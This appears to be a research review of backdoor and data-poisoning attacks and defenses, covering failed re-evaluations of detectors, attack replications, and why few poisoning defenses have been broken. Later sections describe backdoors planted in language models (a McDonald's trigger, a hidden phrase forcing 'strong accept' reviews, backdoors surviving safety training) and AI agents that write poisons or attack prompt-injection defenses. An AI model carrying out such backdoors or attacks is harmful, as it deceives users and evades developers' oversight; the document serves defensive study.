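In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) examined three well-known methods for detecting backdoors in finished models. They used only small, fixed triggers that all three should detect, and found two situations in which each method fails.

**Neural Cleanse** reconstructs the smallest possible trigger pattern for each class, then computes

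(median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

and flags the model if the result exceeds 2. With only two classes this can never happen. Suppose the patterns have sizes 10 and 90. The median is 50, both sizes are 40 away from it, and the result is 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or 0.67. Any other pair of different sizes also gives 0.67, because both are always equally far from their median. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, backdoored or not.

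Neural Cleanse also performed poorly on large networks. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of eight combinations of network and dataset. Neural Cleanse told the two models apart in only one combination, flagged both in two, and flagged neither in five. One pair per combination is a small sample, but the scores of the clean and backdoored models also grew closer as the networks became deeper.

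**ABS** stimulates individual neurons to find any that push the model toward one class, then tries to reconstruct a trigger from them. It flags a model if the reconstructed trigger works on more than 88% of images. When the attacker had poisoned 11% of the data, which is already more than most papers use, ABS missed backdoors that worked more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suspect that only very heavy poisoning concentrates a backdoor in a few neurons.

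In their other test of ABS, they added a backdoor to a clean model while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time in both networks they tried, and ABS scored the backdoored models almost the same as the clean ones. They say none of their cases is an adaptive attack, but this one comes close, because limiting the weight changes spreads the backdoor over many neurons, which violates the assumption ABS relies on. An untrusted supplier could train a model this way, so it is reasonable to count ABS as broken here.

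Pang and colleagues had found ABS the best of five model detectors, with a score above the usual cutoff for all seven attacks they could test it on. The two teams used different attacks and scored ABS differently, which may explain the disagreement. A defense should therefore not be judged on a single benchmark result.

**MNTD** trains thousands of small models, some with backdoors, and then trains a classifier to recognize the backdoored ones from their outputs. Its inventors mainly reported AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. A high AUC doesn't provide the cutoff needed to classify a single model. When Qiu and colleagues set the cutoff using the training models, MNTD classified new models correctly about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

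The scores also depended heavily on how long the inspected model had been trained. In one test on CIFAR-10, training the clean models for eight passes through the data instead of four lowered the AUC from 96% to 50%. With larger, fully trained networks, the AUC was 43%. When the clean models were trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones, it fell to 13%. This means MNTD usually rated the clean models as more suspicious, apparently because it had learned to recognize well-trained models.

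All of these cases except the limited-weights attack on ABS are failed re-evaluations. They are unusually informative because Qiu and colleagues explain several of the failures. The problem with two-class models follows from a formula, so fixing it would require a new formula rather than different settings.

### Attacks that worked only in the laboratory

Re-runs have found problems with attacks too. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced four attacks that change only training data, then altered one part of each experiment at a time. One attack, "feature collision", is the frog attack by Shafahi and colleagues. Another, "convex polytope", surrounds the target with several poisoned images in the latent representation. The other two are backdoor attacks. Each success rate comes from 100 trials on CIFAR-10.

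| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimizer, normalized data, random crops and flips | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Victim's network differs from the attacker's | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

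The 12% for convex polytope appears as 19% elsewhere in the paper. Some entries match the top row because the original setup already had that feature. For example, the original convex polytope attack used ResNet-18.

Most of these changes make the experiment more like ordinary practice. Random crops and flips are routine in training image classifiers, and an attacker often doesn't know which network the victim will use. Attacks on a single target were also sensitive to the exact image used. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time.

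The poisoning rate turned out to be a poor measure of an attacker's strength. When the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000 with the poisoning rate held at 1%, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Tests of a defense at "1% poison" in two different papers may therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran six attacks under the same rules. When the victim trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch with 500 poisoned images, five of them succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues later used to test their own defense, averaged 26%. Poisoning is still a danger in other settings; for example, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time when the victim adapted a network that the attacker also had, and 44% of the time when the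 victim trained from scratch on a dataset with 200 classes.

### Easy and hard targets

Even a correct average success rate can hide wide variation between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 test pictures of planes misclassified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but about 59% of the 900 picture-class pairs succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

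To predict which targets are hard, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and checked after every epoch whether the network classified the picture correctly. An image's score is

correct predictions / (100 × 40)

A picture that the networks get right from early in training has a score near 1. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 highest-scoring pictures and 94% of the time on the 50 lowest.

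That gap probably exaggerates the effect of poisoning, because clean networks often misclassify the low-scoring pictures anyway. The attack succeeded in 99% of trials on one picture of a car, but clean networks already misclassified that picture more than 97% of the time. In about 13% of the combinations across all ten classes, the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues removed those cases from a later analysis but do not say whether they removed them from this one.

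The score is also better at picking out extremes than at ranking typical images. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, though it was −0.51 for bullseye polytope. On the 200-class dataset the pattern was inconsistent and sometimes reversed, perhaps because the networks had too few images per class. The finding that targets differ greatly comes directly from the attack results and does not depend on the score.

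### How a useless defense can look strong

When models are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 under Schwarzschild and colleagues' rules, the five weaker attacks each succeed no more than 3% of the time, even with no defense. A defense that returned the training data unchanged would therefore seem to stop all five, but gradient matching would still succeed 26% of the time.

Reporting each attack's success rate without the defense would expose this mistake, but Abad and colleagues note that many papers omit that figure. In their own ImageNet-1K experiments, AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time even against undefended models, so they excluded both attacks when breaking down their ImageNet results by trigger type.

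Comparing a defense with an undefended model can also mislead if the two are trained with different settings. Suppose a defense does nothing, but its code adds random crops and flips and switches to the standard optimizer, while the undefended model is trained as in the original attack paper. The convex polytope attack's success rate falls from 88% to 12%, and the defense gets credit for a 76-point drop that ordinary training would have produced.

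A strong attack can also fail by luck. Suppose an attack always succeeds on half of all possible targets and never on the other half, so its true success rate is 50%. The inventor of a useless defense tests it on five targets picked at random. Of the 32 equally likely patterns of easy and hard targets, six contain at most one easy target, so about 19% of the time the defense appears to hold the attack to 20% or less. Running eight trials per target gives 40 results but does not help, because each target gives the same result every time. The inventor would need to test more targets and try the same ones on an undefended model.

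## Why fewer poisoning defenses have been publicly broken

Researchers have publicly broken more than thirty defenses against adversarial examples. Nobody keeps a similar total for poisoning defenses, but we can get a rough one by counting the cases in which an attack beat a defense within its claimed threat model.

| Type of defense | Broken | Researchers who broke them |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier filters for simple models | 5 | Koh and colleagues |
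| Filters that search latent representations | 4 | Tang and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
| Repairs for backdoored models | 1 to 9 | Xu and Koffas |
| Detectors for backdoored models | 1 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Graph defenses | 2 | Mujkanovic and colleagues |
| Federated learning defenses | 5 | Baruch and colleagues; Fang and colleagues; Shejwalkar and Houmansadr |
| Total | 18 to 26 | |

The range comes from Grond, an attack its designers trained against one pruning method but which also survived eight other repairs. The tally surely misses some cases and includes five generic outlier filters that came without precise claims.

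So the gap is smaller than the reputations of the two fields suggest, and part of it may exist because there are fewer poisoning defenses to break. Carlini and colleagues chose adversarial-example defenses for their benchmark because so many exist. They found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose or study one, so thirty breaks is a rate of 1.8%. Poisoning defenses would have the same rate if researchers had published between 1,000 and 1,400 of them. The known counts are much lower, at 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading conferences and about 70 computer-vision defenses by 2022, but each covers only part of the field. Attackers may have broken a larger share of poisoning defenses than of adversarial-example defenses.

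### Breaks that nobody lists

Three papers account for most of the broken adversarial-example defenses. They tested ten, nine and thirteen defenses individually and reported whether each was broken. Poisoning researchers more often publish a new named attack, such as TaCT, and list the defenses it beat in a results table. Someone who wants to know whether a particular defense still works has to search the attack papers for results on it.

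Federated learning probably has the most breaks that the table leaves out. In the abstract of *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) write that advanced attacks have broken all earlier robust rules for combining updates. They then attack several newer rules that clip or filter updates, and report that these are vulnerable too. Their "all" is too sweeping, but a full list of breaks would clearly be longer than the five in the table.

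Counting every defense that does badly in an attack paper would overstate how many have been broken, however. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent plant backdoors in language models, then tried four methods of removing or suppressing them. They conclude that agent-made backdoors are harder to remove than handmade ones. Against CROW, the agent's backdoors survived best of the five types tested, with success rates of 90% and 93% on two tasks. But after ordinary fine-tuning on one of those tasks, the agent's backdoor was the weakest of the five, at 69%. The handmade backdoors also usually survived more than 65% of the time. The agent had not adapted its attack to any of the four methods, so these results count as failed re-evaluations rather than broken defenses.

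### The price of an attempt

An attacker who poisons training data has to train a new model to test each new version of the poison, while an attacker who alters test images can keep testing on the same trained model.

Suppose a network trains on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and that one attack step on an image takes about as much computation as one training step on an image.

- 100-step attack on 1,000 test images: 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 image steps
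- one training run: 50,000 × 100 = 5 million image steps
- 100 training runs: 500 million image steps

Testing 100 versions of the poison therefore takes 5,000 times as much computation as attacking the finished model. On a processor that handles 10,000 image steps a second, the attack takes ten seconds, while retraining for all 100 versions takes almost 14 hours.

Real experiments are slower. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. At that rate, 100 runs would take six days, which is inconvenient but manageable for a research group. Fine-tuning a language model can be faster. In *AutoBackdoor*, it took 5.5 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with eight billion parameters. At the price the paper implies, about $2.50 an hour, 100 such runs would cost around $23.

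Training a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why security research on language models has stalled. A rigorous test needs at least two training runs, one with the poison and one without. A hundred runs would cost hundreds of millions, which rules out the kind of search that broke the adversarial-example defenses.

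Random variation between runs adds to the work of developing an attack, because each version of the poison has to be tested several times. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) attacks AI agents that rewrite their own instructions as they gain experience. It tests every version of the poison on five fresh runs of such an agent and averages the results. In one example, three successive versions scored 60, 40 and 79.5, and the method discarded the second. Each run makes up a fifth of the average, so one unlucky run could have determined whether the method kept a version.

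Still, the computation needed for retraining explains less than it seems to, because most of the successful attackers didn't search by retraining. Koh and colleagues' fastest attack took 27 seconds, and Qi and colleagues got past four filters by reasoning about how the filters work. Tang and colleagues searched by brute force for a month and found nothing. Heavy computation also can't explain why few outsiders attacked backdoor repairs before 2024, because looking for an altered trigger on a finished, repaired model takes no more computation than looking for an adversarial example.

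### No agreed limit on the attacker

Rando and colleagues note that the pixel limits in adversarial-example papers never covered everything a real attacker might do, but they let researchers compare methods. A claim about poisoning depends on many more conditions: what share of the data the attacker can change, whether they can change labels or only images, how visible the trigger may be, and whether they know the network, the rest of the data or the training settings. These conditions are rarely the same in two papers, and when a defense fails, its inventor can often point to one that the attacker violated.

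Papers that present attacks sometimes give defenders a reason to discount the results. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) presents an attack on federated learning in which one adversary controls several participants and knows the server's aggregation rule. Its ethics section says this adversary is stronger than current defenses allow for, because they expect a single attacker working alone. But Krum and trimmed mean were published with claims of protection against nearly half of the participants, so a group of attackers is well within the claim for at least those two rules.

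Disputes about scope have probably delayed breaks more than they have prevented them. In 2019, Tan and Shokri defeated two clustering filters with an attack outside the filters' threat models, and by 2022 attacks that only poisoned the training data had defeated both. A vague threat model may do more harm by discouraging researchers from trying to break a defense at all, since the work could take months and the defense's inventors could then dismiss it.

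### Who moves first

A poisoner has to commit to the poisoned data before the defender trains on it. In the notation used earlier, where S(D, P) is the attacker's success with poison P against defense D, the difference comes down to a standard inequality:

max over P of [min over D of S(D, P)] ≤ min over D of [max over P of S(D, P)]

On the left, the attacker picks the poison first and the defender picks the best response. On the right, the defender commits first and the attacker responds, an order that is never worse for the attacker and is often better.

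*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting where the attackers are users trying to avoid facial recognition and the defender is a company building a face-recognition system. The users slightly alter the photos they post online with tools such as LowKey or Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads. If the company scrapes these photos and trains its system on them, the system should then fail to recognize the same people in unaltered photos.

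The tests used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the person seeking protection. The tools worked against one standard system, which misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and protected people 55–77% of the time.

The company can run the public tool on photos of other people and train its system to give each original and its altered copy the same identity. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with half of the celebrities, and the error rate for protected users fell to that of the average user. The company can also train a detector for altered photos, and theirs found them with 99.8% precision and recall.

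The other response is to wait for a better face-recognition model and apply it to the old photos. An updated version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model it targeted but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. These results are a little weaker as evidence for waiting than they seem. MagFace came out a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the tools failed against models they weren't designed to fool, rather than against later ones. A separate experiment tested the effect of time more directly, though with adversarial examples instead of poison. Images made to fool four leading networks from 2015 also fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

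Switching to a newer tool doesn't protect users who have already posted photos altered with an older one. When half of a person's photos carried the original Fawkes changes and half carried the updated ones, the error rate on the model that the update targeted was 6% instead of 100%. The tools also came too late for anyone whose unaltered photos were already online.

This is good evidence that poison can lose its effect over time, but weaker evidence about malicious poisoning. A saboteur has no reason to release the attack tool publicly, so the defender can't use it to generate training examples. A saboteur also may need only one company to train one vulnerable model, whereas protecting someone's privacy means defeating every face-recognition system for years.

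A poisoner must act before the defender trains the model, but this order doesn't explain why researchers have publicly broken few defenses. Someone attacking a published defense reads about it before designing the poison, so the defense's inventor has committed first, just as with adversarial examples. The attacker is still at a disadvantage because training is random. The defender trains a new network after the poison is fixed, and that network may differ from the one the attacker practiced on. Attackers can reduce this problem by practicing on several copies, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did with ProGNN.

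Backdoor attackers also get another turn at test time, which Zhu and colleagues used to alter the trigger after the repair.

### Attacks that fail on their own

The original version of Fawkes, which was downloaded half a million times, substantially raised the error rate of only the model it was built to fool. Any other system would have seemed to resist it even without a defense. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran attacks on image classifiers and found the same problem in several of them.

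Backdoors in language models can also be too weak to test a defense well, depending on how the model was trained. Li and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in a model that reviews scientific papers, so that a hidden phrase would get any paper a "strong accept". The backdoor worked up to 56% of the time when the model had first learned to review from clean examples. It worked less than 23% of the time when the model learned only from the poisoned data, even with half of the examples poisoned.

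Weak attacks make defenses look good and may also keep researchers from breaking them later. A researcher whose existing attack fails against a new defense learns little and usually publishes nothing. The defense then goes unchallenged until someone finds a stronger attack. For example, trimmed mean looked safe on the Purchase dataset until a third adaptive attack appeared.

### People and tools

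Nobody has counted how many people are able to break defenses against poisoning or against adversarial examples. The breaks in the table come from nine papers by largely separate teams, so poisoning research does not obviously lack people who can attack defenses. But it has no team that repeatedly works through a conference's new defenses. In research on adversarial examples, Carlini co-wrote all three of the large studies. He and Tramèr both worked on the facial-recognition study and on *Position*, but neither paper surveys a conference's new poisoning defenses.

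Poisoning defenses have no standard test suite like AutoAttack, which works on almost any image classifier because it needs only the finished model and the limit on pixel changes. A poisoning equivalent would have to run each defense's training code many times and would need an agreed limit on what the attacker may change.

Public benchmarks exist, but they mostly run fixed attacks. The largest effort was TrojAI, a US intelligence research program that started in 2020 and ran a public leaderboard for detecting backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that it concentrated on finished models because organizations often get models from outside suppliers and can't see the training data. The program didn't cover defenses that look for poisoned data, so its large collection of test models didn't test them.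 They also write that they involved outside researchers less than they had hoped.

Federated learning comes closest to having a standard adaptive attack. Other researchers can reuse Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method by changing the rule in its simulated server. *EnCAgg* does this for its own defense, which reduces the updates to a few dimensions and clusters them. The attacker knows the rule, sees some or all of the honest updates, and simulates the whole filter to look for updates that resemble honest ones in the few dimensions the filter examines but do harm in the rest. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for federated learning, makes such tests easier to set up because researchers can combine its defenses and attacks freely.

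### Are the defenses simply better?

A few defenses come with a guarantee that no attack can overturn. Goldblum and colleagues mention differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much the model can depend on any single example. In its strictest form, with a privacy setting ε, changing k examples can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most

e^(kε)

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 2% chance of misclassifying the attacker's target, and ε is 0.1. Ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2% × e¹, or 5.4%. With 50 poisoned examples, the factor is e⁵, about 148, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Guarantees like this hold against every attacker who meets their assumptions, but only for small amounts of poison. They can explain why the few defenses that have them have not been broken.

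Most defenses have no such guarantee, so their survival is weak evidence of strength unless someone has seriously tried to break them. Researchers still publish new defenses without that test. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters datasets of images and captions, did well across 19 attack configurations but lists adaptive attacks among its remaining limitations. TrojAI's results don't suggest that defenses are unusually strong either. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, and report that methods based on statistics of the weights performed much worse on large models. Searching for the trigger held up better but took more computation.

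Some direct evidence suggests that poisoning is hard for the attacker. Poison often transfers badly to a newly trained network, and the Adaptive-Blend attack works only within a certain range of poisoning rates. In language models, later training may also erase the poison, though *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) cites mixed results. Backdoors that researchers planted in a Claude model by fine-tuning survived standard safety training, especially in larger models, but backdoors planted during pretraining to make models comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

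Rando and colleagues would attribute the lack of progress to the difficulty of the problem. They compare six areas of security research on language models on seven points: whether researchers can define success, limit the attacker, tell where one piece of data ends and another begins, search for strong attacks, build defenses on firm principles, measure harm and usefulness, and reproduce results. Poisoning is the only area they mark as difficult on all seven. They mark jailbreaks, prompt injection and unlearning as difficult on six points each, and membership inference, which means working out whether a model was trained on a particular text, as difficult on three.

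The marks are judgments with no fixed scale, so a seven does not mean much worse than a six. They also concern language models, while most of the defenses in the table above protect small image classifiers, spam filters or graph networks, where success is easy to define and experiments are easy to repeat. The argument applies better to recent filters for training text. If outsiders can't afford to test such a defense on a leading model, its inventors usually can't either, and the lack of a published break then means only that nobody has looked for one.

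Rando and colleagues also set out four views opposed to their own, and some of them carry more weight for poisoning than for jailbreaks:

- **Researchers have chosen harder problems.** On this view, the field dropped artificial limits because it now studies real attackers. That is a fair description of work on poisoned web data. But nothing prevents someone from also defining a small, fixed poisoning problem, and Rando and colleagues would like researchers to do so.
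- **Some behavior is always wrong.** A model should never explain how to build a bomb, so a developer can try to suppress that answer in every context. The same approach could stop a backdoor that unlocks such answers. It wouldn't help against a backdoor like the one in *AutoBackdoor* that recommends McDonald's whenever a prompt mentions fast food, since recommending McDonald's is sometimes fine.
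- **Several imperfect layers may be enough.** Reese and colleagues recommend this too, combining careful data sourcing, checks on where models come from, and monitoring. Rando and colleagues object that complicated, secretive systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- **Newer models are harder to attack.** Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but say the worst case has barely improved. For jailbreaks that is a strong reply, because an attacker can try thousands of prompts. Someone who poisons a web page may get one chance per training run and no feedback, so improvement in the average case is worth more there.

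### Checking the explanations against graphs and federated learning

Outside researchers have attacked poisoning defenses most systematically on graphs and in federated learning, and the defenses did badly in both areas. A good explanation of why fewer poisoning defenses have been publicly broken should also account for these results.

The amount of computation needed to test an attack fits the record in graph learning and federated learning. Graph networks are small enough to retrain many times, and a malicious participant in federated learning can test an update against the server's rule without retraining anything. The lack of an agreed limit on the attacker's power in other areas also fits fairly well as an explanation, because researchers in these two areas state that power as a number, such as a share of edges or of participants. People can still dispute whether the number is realistic,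 as Shejwalkar and colleagues later did when they argued that an attacker could never control 20% of the phones in a large network.

Weak attacks fit both areas closely, since the defenses in each looked good until someone built a stronger attack.

The order of moves explains the evidence only in federated learning, where the attacker gets a new turn every round. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), for example, the attacker studies the combined model that the server sends back and keeps adjusting how well the malicious updates blend in. On graphs, adaptive attacks hurt defenses about as much under poisoning as under evasion. If the order of moves were the reason, poisoning defenses would have held up better, because a poisoner commits before training and an evasion attacker doesn't.

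The weakest explanation is that poisoning defenses are simply stronger, because stronger defenses should also have survived on graphs, and these did not. Graphs may be an exception, since graph attackers know the whole dataset and graph poisoning also works as a test-time attack. But the explanation would then apply only where the attacker sees little of the data and the test inputs stay clean, and outsiders have tested those cases least.

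A shortage of specialists would explain why there are few attempts to break these defenses, but not how those attempts turn out, and Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven graph defenses in a single paper. Poor record-keeping doesn't affect whether a defense survives an attack either, though it explains why breaks of federated learning defenses are so hard to count.

### AI agents as attackers

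If breaking poisoning defenses takes skilled labor, AI agents could reduce the amount needed. They already write attacks on other kinds of defenses. In an updated version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues report that their best group of agents broke 37% of real adversarial-example defenses. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* gave coding assistants the code of three defenses against prompt injection. The assistants worked out the hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks to exploit them, raising attack success rates by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented new attack algorithms against language models. The paper argues that every defense should at least be tested against this kind of automated attack.

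Agents have automated poisoning attacks, but not the study of defenses against them. The agent in *AutoBackdoor* picks a natural-sounding trigger, writes the poisoned examples, revises awkward ones up to three times, and starts the fine-tuning. This takes about 21 minutes and costs around 30 cents. GPT-4, acting as a judge, spotted only 5–8% of the resulting prompts, but nearly all of those with a crude inserted word. However, the agent aimed only to write natural text, and it never saw the code of the defenses that Li and colleagues tried afterwards.

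*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* describes a method that also diagnoses why a version of the poison failed and rewrites it. In one case the target agent had dismissed the planted rule as a matter of output formatting, so the next version presented it as a step in reading a table. But the obstacle was the way the target agent learns, not a published defense.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published case of an AI agent reading a poisoning defense's code and designing an attack to beat it. Such an agent would save researchers time, but it would still need the training runs. It would therefore help most with defenses for small image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, where 100 runs cost tens to hundreds of dollars, and least with defenses for large models trained from scratch.
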